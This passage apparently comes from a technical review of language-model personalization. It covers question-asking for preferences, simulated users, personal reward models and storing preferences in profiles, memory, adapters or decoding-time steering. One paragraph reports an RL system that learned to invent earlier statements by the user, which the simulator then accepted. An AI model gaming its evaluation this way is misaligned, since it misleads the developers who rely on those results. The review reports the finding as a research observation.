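Suppose there are four equally likely types, A to D, and users answer wrongly 20% of the time, roughly the error rate from the three-day repeat test. The first question separates A and B from C and D, and the answer points to A or B. Types A and B each get 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, while C and D each get 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing by the total of 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.4 each for A and B and 0.1 each for C and D. The second question separates A and C from B and D, and the answer points to A or C.

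| | A | B | C | D | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 bits |
| After the first answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.72 bits |
| After the second answer | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.44 bits |

Each of these questions yields 0.28 bits of information. An opening question that separated A from the other three would yield only 0.21 on average, because its answer is easier to guess in advance. Repeating the first question instead of asking the crosswise one would yield 0.18.

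Two questions would identify the user's type if the answers contained no errors. With errors, a system that treats this user as type A will be wrong 36% of the time. Asking both questions again and getting the same answers would raise the probability of A to 89%.

In this symmetrical example, the best second question is the same whatever the first answer was, but with real correlations it often depends on that answer. When one simulated user strongly wanted a conversational tone, CAPE asked next about humour. When another strongly rejected that tone, CAPE asked about formal definitions.

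Bose and colleagues tested the system on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems, with five questions per user. They scored the final answers on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the user's profile:

| Method | Medical | Maths | Social | Commonsense | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
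| Reinforcement learning, five questions | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

The reinforcement learning system was a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained to ask questions using a reward based on the quality of the final answer. CAPE, with about 12,000 parameters, beat it by 12 points. A reward given only at the end doesn't show which question helped, and the larger model settled into a fixed routine. In one medical problem, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything they cared about.

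Telling the model what people want on average, without asking the person anything, achieves about three-quarters of the possible gain. CAPE's five questions add only 5 points. Choosing the questions well matters less than knowing how preferences are correlated. Five adaptive questions did about as well as six random ones, but without the learned correlations, extra questions barely improved on the average profile.

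A developer would still need a source of complete profiles, and CAPE's questions come from a fixed list. The test also favored this approach. CAPE asks users what they want, and the same profile supplied both a simulated user's replies and the standard for judging the final answer. Stated wishes therefore could not differ from reactions to the answer, whereas Kirk and colleagues found only a weak link between stated wishes and reactions to real answers in PRISM. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test noisy, inconsistent or changing preferences.

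### How far simulated users resemble real ones

Zollo and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard but consider it impractical, or even impossible, to use throughout a method's development. Money is only part of the reason, since many laboratories could afford one study like *PRISM-X*, whose participants earned about £5,500 in total for comparing four models. But a developer may want to test a new version every day, and people can't judge the same answers afresh each time. With a simulated user, the developer can also check results against the preferences they assigned.

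Most simulated users are language models playing a role. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that research on training assistants through simulation consistently relies on such models, despite growing evidence that they are too predictable, cooperative and well organized.

*PRISM-X* is the most direct test of simulated users for personalization. Kirk and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, playing each of the 530 participants based on that person's PRISM profile. The simulation recovered the broad ranking of the four models, but it matched individual judgments far less closely than people's own consistency would allow. The simulated users also raised different topics, resembled each other more than real people do, and were more influenced by an answer's position on the screen. A simulation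 like this can help a developer choose one model for everybody, but personalization depends on individual judgments, which the simulation predicted poorly.

Zhou and colleagues found similar problems in customer service. They compared 31 simulators with real people on style, information sharing, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, ratings and the agent's success rate, and combined these into a score out of 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Simulators gave all their details at the start, and they quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people objected. This inflated the agent's success rate by making its job easier. Tests of a system that learns from corrections would also be misleading, because the simulators would make too few. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users,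 and four models specialized for simulation or human-like behaviour scored only 46.9 to 67.2.

*SimulatorArena* reports more encouraging results for simulators given a profile of the user's background and message style. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human ratings, where 1 would mean an identical order. Its tasks, maths tutoring and document writing, may be easier cases because people largely agree on whether an explanation makes sense or a document does its job.

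Simulation can bias results in either direction. When Zollo and colleagues prompted a reward model with 500 different personas, a majority of personas agreed on the best answer to nearly 90% of requests, which leaves little to personalize. With their weighted mixtures, a majority agreed on only about half. As a population, the mixtures also matched US survey opinions better than several language models did, but this does not show that any single mixture resembles a person. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that the mixtures depict human behaviour faithfully. The preferences of these simulated users are also always consistent, which makes them easier to learn than those of real people.

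Developers sometimes deliberately remove inconsistent choices from the data. For *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen and colleagues showed most of their simulated users each pair of answers in both orders and kept only the choices that stayed the same. The language model that simulated each user then judged the personalized results, using the same description of that user. The simulations show that the method can recover a consistent preference, and a small trial with people found a similar pattern. But we can't tell from the simulations how many choices the method would need from someone who contradicts themselves on a third of repeated comparisons.

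A simulator and the system it is meant to test can also exploit each other's weaknesses. When Bose and colleagues tried simulated users who elaborated on their answers, the reinforcement learning system learned to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulator responded as if the user had said them. They switched to simulated users who answered briefly and volunteered nothing.

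## Learning a personal reward from a few comparisons

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reports that fitting a reward model usually takes thousands of comparisons, and sometimes hundreds of thousands, but one person might supply only ten. At a 20% error rate, each comparison provides at most 0.28 bits of information, so ten can distinguish only about seven types of user.

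A few comparisons may be enough to place a person among other people whose preferences the model has already learned. Methods for learning a personal reward therefore fit a large shared part of the model to everyone's comparisons and a small personal part to one user's.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) points to attribution as another difficulty besides scarcity. A user who picked an answer may have liked its content, its tone or its layout, and the choice doesn't show which.

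Three papers from 2024 introduced the main designs for the personal part: a learned vector, an ideal point and a hidden variable. In 2025, researchers reduced it to a short list of weights or replaced it with a written summary.

### A vector for each user

The most direct design stores a vector, meaning a list of numbers, for each user and learns it in training. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, give user u the vector

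e_u = e_0 + o_u,

where e_0 is common to all users and o_u is that user's own offset. The language model receives the vector in front of the request, as if it were a few extra words.

Li and colleagues skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. DPO relies on a mathematical result about policies that maximize a reward while paying a penalty for differing from the original model. The reward can be recovered from such a policy's own probabilities, apart from a term that is the same for every answer to a request:

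r(x, y, u) = β · log( π(y | x, u) / π_0(y | x) ).

Here π is the personalized model, π_0 is the original, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer has a high reward for user u if the personalized model is much likelier to write it than the original was. With this reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, training can make each user's choices as probable as possible. Every comparison counts twice, once with the user's own vector and once with e_0 alone:

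loss = −α · log sigmoid(gap using e_u) − (1 − α) · log sigmoid(gap using e_0),

where "gap" is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's and α, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms. The second term turns e_0 into a description of the typical user, which the system applies to newcomers. A newcomer therefore gets no benefit from this design until further training produces an offset, unless they also describe themselves in words.

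In a controlled test, Li and colleagues took ten people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and relabelled them so that seven people always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. Li and colleagues count this as a success, because an empty summary has the highest reward under the rule "shorter is better" and the training data contained no empty summaries to copy. In a product it would be a failure, because someone who always picks the shorter of two summaries has had no chance to say that an empty one would be too short.

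They also tested the method on PRISM, the dataset of ratings from 1,500 people. GPT-4o, playing the user, compared the personalized model with one that had each user's written profile but no learned vector. It preferred the personalized model in 62% to 66% of 76 cases. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 11 points either way.

### Ideal points and mixtures

An ideal-point model avoids the empty summary by giving each preference an optimum. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed that each person has an ideal point in a space of options and prefers whichever option lies closer to it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that political scientists have long used such models to represent differences in preference. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, apply the idea to reward models. In its simplest form,

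P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = sigmoid( d(y₂)² − d(y₁)² ),

where d is an answer's distance from the user's ideal point. Suppose that only length matters, that we measure it in hundreds of words, and that the user's ideal is 2. Answers of 100 and 350 words have squared distances of 1 and 2.25, so the gap is 1.25 and the user picks the shorter one 78% of the time. An empty answer has a squared distance of 4 and would usually lose to either.

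In practice nobody knows the right space in advance. PAL trains a neural network on everybody's comparisons to map requests and answers into a space where distance matches people's judgments. It then builds each user's ideal point a_u from K shared prototypes:

a_u = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K, with no weight below 0 and all weights adding up to 1.

For a new user, the developer freezes everything else and learns only the K weights. The restriction on the weights helps when data are scarce, but a mixture can only produce points between the prototypes. If the prototypes are at 100, 200 and 500 words, no mixture suits someone who wants 50.

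A second version of PAL lets a user's ideal point depend on the request. It can therefore represent some preferences that change with context, such as wanting a short answer to a factual question but a long one to a request for advice.

### A hidden variable inferred from comparisons

With both of those designs, the developer has to run some training to place a new user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces variational preference learning (VPL), which trains a second network, called an encoder, to place users. The encoder takes in a user's comparisons and outputs a bell-shaped distribution over a hidden variable z. The mean is the best guess about the user, and the variance measures how uncertain that guess is. The reward model takes z as an extra input, giving r(x, y, z). For a new user,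 the developer only has to run the encoder on that person's comparisons.

Training repeatedly picks a user, encodes some of their comparisons, draws a value of z from the resulting distribution and uses it to predict the user's choices. It maximizes

average log P(choices | z) − β · KL( encoder's distribution, standard bell curve ).

The KL term measures how far this user's distribution is from a standard one shared by all users. The first term favours any z that improves predictions, while the second penalizes information about the user, which discourages the encoder from memorizing individual answers.

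Because VPL estimates its own uncertainty, it can also choose the most informative questions to ask. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues reached the same performance with half as many questions this way. Comparisons show which answer a user prefers but give little information about the size of the scores, and the learned rewards came out on very different scales for different users. This disrupted the training of a single policy for all of them, so Poddar and colleagues replaced each score with the probability that the item would be preferred to others from the data, which always lies between 0 and 1.

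The text experiment for VPL used two kinds of simulated user, one who always chose the more helpful answer and one who always chose the more honest. VPL correctly predicted 74.8% of choices, against 49.8% for a shared reward model. But the experiment included only pairs on which the two kinds of user disagreed. A shared model can't do better than chance when two equally common types always disagree, so this is about the most favourable test a personal method could have.

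### Shared features and personal weights

In 2025, several groups moved to a simpler formula. The shared model gives each answer a score on each of several features, and the personal part is one weight per feature:

r(x, y, u) = w_u · f(x, y) = w_u1 · f₁(x, y) + … + w_uJ · f_J(x, y).

Suppose there are two features, detail and formality, and a user's weights are (2, −1), so the user likes detail and dislikes formality. Answer A is 0.5 higher than answer B on detail and 0.2 higher on formality. The score gap is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the predicted chance that the user picks A is sigmoid(0.8), or 0.69.

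Now suppose the user picks B. One step of the standard update is

new w_u = old w_u + η · (outcome − prediction) · feature difference,

where the outcome is 1 for A and 0 for B, and η sets the size of the step. With η = 1, the change is −0.69 × (0.5, 0.2), or (−0.345, −0.138), and the weights become about (1.66, −1.14). The predicted chance of A for the same pair falls from 69% to 65%. If the user had picked A, as expected, the weights would have moved less than half as far, and the prediction would have risen to 71%.

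This small example also shows the attribution problem. The weight on detail changed two and a half times as much as the weight on formality only because the answers differed more in detail. The user may have rejected A just for being too formal. A second pair with equal detail but different formality would help show which difference mattered to the user.

After each new answer, Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, refits the weights to all of the user's answers, with a penalty on large weights. Since the features are fixed by then, this is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution. The penalty pulls a new user's weights towards zero, which means no preference. Li and colleagues instead assume that a user without data has the typical user's preferences, which is usually a better guess.

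Learning the features is harder, because the weights are also unknown and the predictions depend only on the product of the two. For example, doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. They get starting values for the features and weights from singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the few patterns that explain most of a table, and then adjust both together. Without those starting values, results varied much more between training runs.

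The table requires several people to have judged the same pairs. PRISM's participants each wrote their own requests, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a language model to simulate users and supply 50 judgments per request. With 40 answers from each new user, using more than six features brought little improvement.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but starts from an existing reward model, which turns each request and answer into 4,096 numbers. LoRe learns to condense these into a handful of base rewards, and each user's weights on them must be non-negative and add up to 1. If a user's taste is the opposite of one base reward, LoRe therefore needs another base reward to capture that taste, whereas PReF can use a negative weight. Bose and colleagues also show that the version of PAL whose ideal point depends on the request is a special case of LoRe's formula. *Capturing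 Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) takes a parallel approach.

### Written summaries

A user can read and correct a written summary of their preferences more easily than a list of weights, and a developer can give the summary to a different model. The reward model takes the summary as input along with the request and the answer.

Language models need training to write good summaries of users. *RLPF* (2024), a study of summaries based on people's activity histories, found that untrained models tended to copy the history or invent details, such as claiming that someone liked *The Godfather* when they had never listed it. The study trained the summarizing model by rewarding it according to how well a second model could predict the person's activity from the summary.

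*Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes PLUS, a similar approach for preferences, which trains the summarizer and the reward model together so that each adapts to the other. PLUS improved accuracy by 11% to 77% over a shared reward model and by 25% over the best earlier personal one. The 77% must be a relative gain, since random guessing is already right half the time. When GPT-4o was given these summaries, its answers beat its default answers in 72% of comparisons.

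Ryan and colleagues avoid training a reward model for each population. Their method, SynthesizeMe, works with 5 to 15 comparisons per user in three steps:

1. A language model guesses which answer the user chose and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to wrong guesses, repeats this on ten random subsets of the comparisons, and keeps the set that best predicts other choices by the same user.
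2. The model writes a short persona from the surviving explanations.
3. The method searches for the past comparisons that are most useful as examples and puts them in the prompt with the persona.

They tested it on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models on their own requests. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the full method raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 56.7% to 62.0%. The examples alone also gave 62.0%, while the persona alone gave 53.7%, so the persona seems to have added nothing for the large model. A persona did help an 8-billion-parameter model, raising its accuracy from 53.7% to 59.2%, when the model used persona-writing instructions optimized with the larger one. These figures have margins of error of about 4 points. On PRISM, the full method gained only 2 to 3 points.

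A single summary also limits the system to one explanation of the user's choices. Shen and colleagues' HyperTrace keeps five written hypotheses. After each choice, a language model scores the available answers as if each hypothesis were true, and the system multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the actual choice under that hypothesis. For 50 PRISM users, HyperTrace correctly predicted 61.4% of choices after the twentieth turn, compared with 54.4% for a running summary. For 50 simulated users from another dataset, the figures were 37.7% and 30.4%. Some of these choices were between more than two answers, so the percentages can't be compared with those for pairs.

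### How the methods compare

The fairest test uses people whose data played no part in training the shared model. For LoRe, Bose and colleagues report these accuracies on such users:

| Data | Comparisons per new user | Shared reward model | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, fairly similar simulated users | 9 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
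| Reddit summaries, 20 real raters | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM, 643 real users | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

The simulation favours LoRe because each PersonalLLM user's score is a weighted sum, which is exactly the form LoRe assumes. The task was also easy, because each pair consisted of the user's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers.

With the Reddit raters, LoRe's gain over the shared model depends on how good the shared model is. After training on 100 comparisons from each of 20 other raters, the shared model scored 60.0% and LoRe 66.2%, a gain of about 6 points. With 150 comparisons from each, as in the table, the shared model improved and the gain fell to about 2 points. Chen and colleagues complain that many datasets come from raters who follow a fixed rubric, which removes the disagreements a personal reward could learn from. That may limit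 the gain here too.

The PRISM result is harder to explain. LoRe gained 10 points from about four comparisons, which at a 20% error rate carry little more than 1 bit in total. If every user had the same weights, LoRe would be equivalent to the shared model in the table, so the personal weights should account for nearly all of the gain. The weights may partly reflect what a person talks about rather than what they like, since PRISM's participants chose their own subjects. A developer could check this by giving each user the weights of another user chosen at random. If accuracy stayed well above 61%, the gain would not depend on users having their own weights.

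Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods by how often simulated users preferred the personalized answer to an ordinary one:

| Method | 5 answers from the user | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

VPL did as well as PReF with five answers but stopped improving after ten. Bose and colleagues also found that VPL made little use of extra comparisons. An encoder has to learn during training how to use a long list of answers, whereas a method that refits the weights uses each new answer automatically.

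In the same simulations, PReF needed five answers to beat a shared reward model. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF. PReF did as well with 15 answers about the most informative pairs as with more than 40 about random pairs.

The advantage was smaller with real people. Shenfeld and colleagues had 28 volunteers make 15 comparisons each and then choose between GPT-4o's default answers and personalized versions. The personalized version, which used features learned entirely from simulated users, won 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%). The random-weights check would be useful here too, because a rewrite that most people like would win more than half the time even if it weren't personalized.

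It's unclear which of the older methods, VPL or PAL, is better. VPL beat PAL by about 20 points in the simulations by Shenfeld and colleagues, while PAL was slightly ahead on both real datasets in the LoRe table. When Ryan and colleagues tested both with a 3-billion-parameter model, PAL led on Chatbot Arena (60.6% to 56.7%) and VPL led on PRISM (58.3% to 56.8%). Each newer method comes out ahead in the paper that introduces it, but researchers rarely tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own.

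Ryan and colleagues also kept only pairs on which five automatic judges disagreed, which partly explains why every method scored so low. On PRISM, VPL with an 8-billion-parameter model scored 58.2%, while SynthesizeMe's prompts scored 55.2% without any reward model training. Combining those prompts with a trained reward model gave the best overall results.

### When the user variable has no effect

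A reward model with a personal component can still give everyone the same scores. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that this happens in VPL through posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs nearly the same distribution for every user. Early in training, z is mostly noise, and the reward model can predict many choices from the request and the answer alone. Once the reward model doesn't use z, the encoder receives almost no signal about how to improve. The KL penalty then pulls the encoder's output towards the standard normal distribution, where the penalty is zero.

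Kim and Kim measured collapse by counting the dimensions of z whose mean varies noticeably between users. Their tests used simulated users who valued different qualities, such as helpfulness or honesty. With an 8-billion-parameter model and one setting of the penalty, they found:

| Simulated users | Active dimensions in VPL | Shared model's accuracy | VPL's accuracy | Accuracy with their fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
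| Two types | 91% | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four types | 0% | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

With four types, VPL collapsed into a shared model at all three penalty strengths tested. The weakest was 0.0000003, so the penalty can't be the only cause. With two types, z varied a great deal between users but added almost nothing to accuracy. A developer should therefore check both whether the personal part varies between users and whether it improves predictions.

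These results look very different from the 74.8% that Poddar and colleagues reported for two types of user. They removed pairs on which the types agreed and drew each user's comparisons from a small fixed pool of questions, which probably made the types easier to recognize.

Kim and Kim's fix starts by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in all of a user's comparisons, which creates an imaginary user with the opposite preferences. The swap changes the sign of the mean of z in a working encoder but leaves it the same in a collapsed one. They therefore add a term to the training loss that penalizes the encoder unless the means for the real and imaginary users point in opposite directions. They also allow more complex distributions and adjust how strongly z affects the reward. Training took only slightly more computation.

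VPL can also fail numerically. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that in two simulated control environments, a humanoid and a robot kitchen, the encoder's mean took on invalid values and training failed. This is easier to notice than collapse, because a collapsed model trains normally and produces plausible scores.

### Minority users and careless answers

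Li and colleagues prove that when a shared reward model predicts how likely users are to choose an answer, its error is larger for the minority than for the majority, and that its error for the minority grows as the majority grows. If 70% of users always pick A and 30% never do, the model predicts a 70% chance of picking A for every user, which is off by 30 percentage points for the majority and 70 for the minority.

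Personal methods reduce this problem but don't remove it, because they start from what most users want. Suppose that 90% of users prefer long answers, 10% prefer short ones, and each choice a user makes has a 20% chance of not matching their preference. After a new user picks a short answer once, the probability that they prefer short answers is only 31%. It reaches 64% after two such choices and 88% after three. A user in the minority therefore has to pick short answers at least twice before the system gives them suitable answers, which users in the majority get from the start.

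More comparisons won't help if the shared features miss something the user cares about. For instance, if no feature distinguishes plain language from technical language, no choice of weights can express a preference for one. Features learned mainly from the majority's disagreements are likely to have such gaps, which will barely lower average accuracy if they affect few users.

The opposite error is to trust a user's answers too much. With six features and ten comparisons, about 75% of all possible answer patterns fit some set of weights perfectly, provided the pairs differ in sufficiently varied ways, so someone who clicked at random would usually appear to have perfectly consistent tastes. With 20 comparisons, the share of patterns that fit falls to 3%.

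The shared part of a model can also overfit, which makes the model less accurate for new users than for users in the training data. For moderately diverse PersonalLLM users, Bose and colleagues found that VPL scored 93.9% on users in the training data and 84.1% on new users. On PRISM, PAL scored 70.8% and 59.0%. Both methods did worse on new users than a shared model without personalization, which scored 87.2% on PersonalLLM and 61.0% on PRISM.

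SynthesizeMe holds back some of a user's comparisons to check its explanations of that user, but this works less well when there are so few comparisons. If a developer tests ten useless explanations on four comparisons, and each prediction is an independent coin flip, there is a 48% chance that at least one explanation predicts all four correctly.

A stronger pull towards the typical user limits the damage from careless answers but makes the system slower to learn unusual preferences. A developer can tune the strength of this pull on data from many users, though the setting with the best average accuracy will mostly suit the majority.

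## Storing preferences and making the model act on them

A personal reward can score finished answers, but an assistant also has to write answers that would score well, so it must keep information about the user between conversations. Developers can store it in four main places: a written profile in the prompt, a searchable memory of past conversations, an adapter, or a set of reward weights that shifts the model's choice of words as it writes.

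### A written profile in the prompt

The simplest method describes the user's preferences in words and includes them with every request. They usually go in the system message, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's text. The user may write these instructions ("avoid jargon"), or a language model may write them by summarizing the user's history.

A 200-word profile of a user's preferences takes up about a kilobyte, and processing it adds little to the time a model needs to answer. The profile is also easy to correct. If the user deletes "avoid jargon", the next answer can be technical. The typical failure is that the model writes much the same answer with the profile as without it.

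In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) ran into this failure in early experiments with open-source models. They suspected that developers had trained these models with the same generic system message, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and so had not taught them to use it.

To address this, they trained one model to follow any stated preference. They took about 66,000 requests and had GPT-4 Turbo write three sets of preferences for each, covering style, the reader's background knowledge, what makes an answer informative, and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo then turned each set into a system message and wrote an answer to suit it, which gave 197,000 examples. Because each request appears with three system messages and three answers, a model can't predict the right one from the request alone and has to use the system message.

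The resulting model, Janus, has 7 billion parameters. On 921 new combinations of request and preferences, human judges rated its answers at least as good as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 72.4% of cases and those of GPT-4 in 66.4%. The judges used written scoring criteria rather than their own preferences, so the result shows that the answers fitted a description, not whether users would like them. Still, a new user only has to describe their preferences, with no further training or other preference data needed.

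### Retrieval from past conversations

A short profile can't hold everything from years of conversations. A retrieval system keeps the conversations outside the model and adds to the prompt only the few passages that seem relevant to the current request. Most such systems use an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system compares the request's vector a with the vector b of each stored passage:

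similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system copies the highest-scoring passages, perhaps five of them, into the prompt.

Search based on similarity typically fails by missing passages that are relevant to a request but differ from it in meaning. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) describe a user who asks an assistant to polish an email that happens to mention a peanut allergy. Later the user asks for a Thai dish, and the assistant suggests pad thai with crushed peanuts. The search can easily miss the allergy because the email has little in common with a request for dinner ideas.

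Some memory systems try to avoid this by having a language model extract short facts, such as "has a peanut allergy", from each conversation as it comes in. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared one such system, Mem0, with plain retrieval, scoring answers from 1 to 5 for awareness of the user's preference. When users had stated the preference directly, the two methods scored about the same (4.48 for Mem0 and 4.45 for retrieval). When users had only revealed it through experiences described over several conversations, Mem0 scored higher (4.29 against 3.70).

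Extracting facts from conversations requires extra calls to a language model, and any mistakes are stored as facts. Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, warn that a system that stores too much turns passing remarks into lasting facts about the user, while one that stores too little throws away evidence it will need later. Some of the systems they review link each fact to the conversation it came from, so that someone can check it.

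Stored text takes up little space. Each simulated user in *Know It, Act on It* has about 80 stored passages totaling some 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 120 kilobytes. A correction to an entry takes effect at once, but if the system also keeps the old conversations, a later search may bring back the outdated preference.

### A personal adapter

An adapter stores preferences in the model's weights. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices, and each layer multiplies its input x by such a matrix, W₀. Ordinary further training changes every number in W₀. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which leaves W₀ alone and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

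output = W₀x + BAx.

Suppose W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W₀. Their product has the same shape as W₀, but it can change the layer's output in only eight independent directions. B is zero when training starts, so the adapter has no effect at first.

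Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a new task requires only a simple change of this kind. Their adapter for GPT-3 took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model itself.

A developer can add BA to W₀ in advance, and the model then runs at its normal speed. Earlier adapters inserted extra layers instead, which slowed a small model by 20% to 30% when it handled one short request at a time. But a merged model serves only one user, so a company that processes many users' requests together has to keep the adapters separate, which adds some computation to each request.

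In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave each user an adapter of this type, a method they called OPPU. They first trained a shared 7-billion-parameter model on a task using other people's data. They then froze it and trained a rank-8 adapter on one person's history, for example to predict which tag that person had given each film. If the history contained only the person's own writing, such as old tweets, they trained the adapter to predict the next word. Each adapter has about 4.2 million parameters and takes up 8 megabytes.

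They tested OPPU on LaMP, the benchmark that mostly measures imitation, using the 100 people with the longest histories for each task:

| Task | Test items | No history | Best retrieval | Written profile | Adapter | Best combination with an adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which paper a researcher cited (accuracy) | 123 | 65.9% | 69.1% | 75.6% | 68.3% | 79.7% |
| Film tags (accuracy) | 3,302 | 47.8% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 60.0% | 64.8% |
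| Product ratings (average error in stars) | 112 | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.321 | 0.179 | 0.143 |
| News headlines (word overlap) | 6,275 | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.187 | 0.191 | 0.199 |

On all seven tasks, the best results came from combining an adapter with retrieval, a profile or both. An adapter alone clearly beat retrieval alone only on product ratings, where the difference was about four stars in total over 112 reviews. Retrieval alone did better than an adapter alone on the three tasks with thousands of test items, one of which is sorting news articles. Written profiles were the least predictable, helping a great deal with citations but making predictions of product ratings worse than using no history.

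Tan and colleagues also tested "behaviour shift" by keeping only the 100 past items least similar to the current request. Retrieval then fell to 62.6% on the citation task, below the model with no history, while the adapter stayed at 68.3%. An adapter can apparently learn general habits from examples that don't resemble the request. But this doesn't test preference change, because a dissimilar item may not contradict what the user wants now. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a user's history may contain conflicting interests, and leave that problem for future work.

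Training 100 adapters one after another took between 12 minutes and 12 hours, depending on the task, or about 7 seconds to 7 minutes per user. Correcting an adapter means removing the outdated items from the history and training again. There is no way to delete one preference on its own, because each training example slightly changes many of the adapter's 4.2 million numbers. Adapters therefore typically fail by continuing to follow old preferences. For example, an adapter trained on three years of formal emails will probably keep producing formal emails after the user has stopped wanting them.

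### Steering the choice of words

A system can also apply a personal reward while the model is writing. The crudest version generates several complete answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Decoding-time steering instead applies the reward to each token. *PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the familiar form of reward, a sum of shared features multiplied by a user's weights. A token is good if it leads to a good answer, so the system needs the total reward expected over the rest of the answer, not just the reward for the next token. Because the reward is a weighted sum, this expected total is also a weighted sum with the same weights. One shared model can therefore learn the features for all users, and when a user's preferences change, only the weights change.

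At each step, PAD takes the ten tokens that the ordinary model considers most likely and gives each token a the score

log π(a | s) + β · w_u · log( π_θ(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ),

where s is the request and the answer so far. The first term is the ordinary model's log probability. In the second, π_θ is a model trained on preference data and π_ref is the same model before that training. This is the ratio that DPO uses as a reward, here applied to one token and split into features. The user's weights are w_u, and β sets how strongly they count.

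Suppose the answer so far is "The drug works by", and the ordinary model gives "inhibiting" a probability of 0.5 and "blocking" 0.3. The only feature is plain language, whose log ratio is −0.3 for "inhibiting" and +0.7 for "blocking". With β = 1, a user with a weight of 0 gets "inhibiting". For a user with a weight of 1, the scores are −0.69 − 0.3 = −0.99 for "inhibiting" and −1.20 + 0.7 = −0.50 for "blocking", so the model writes "blocking". The output switches at a weight of about 0.51.

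In the experiments, a small extra layer converted a description such as "expert and comprehensive" into the weights, which are 4,096 numbers that take about 8 kilobytes to store. New weights apply from the next token onwards. However, PAD slowed generation. A set of answers took 256 seconds instead of 120 when PAD always chose the top-scoring token, and 358 seconds when it sampled among the candidates. Memory use on the graphics card doubled to 34 gigabytes.

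Writing the preference into the prompt takes much less computation than PAD, but PAD gave better results. With GPT-4 as the judge, PAD beat the unpersonalized model 84% of the time when aiming for one quality (helpful, harmless or humorous), compared with 78% for a written instruction. When aiming for all three, PAD won 78% of the time and the written instruction 76%. On a second set of requests, again aiming for all three, they won 69% and 60% of the time. PAD also beat written instructions on eight combinations of qualities that were not in its training data, such as expert and creative.

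The typical failure is steering too hard. Raising β increases the reward scores at first, but past some point helpfulness and harmlessness fall, probably because the system starts to choose words that the ordinary model rightly gave low probability. Steering also requires access to the model's token probabilities at every step, which rules it out for many developers who use a commercial model through an API.

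### Choosing between them

| Place | Data needed | Storage per user | Added delay | Can the user read it? | Can someone delete one item? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written profile | One sentence, or a history to summarize | About 1 KB | Very small | Yes | Yes |
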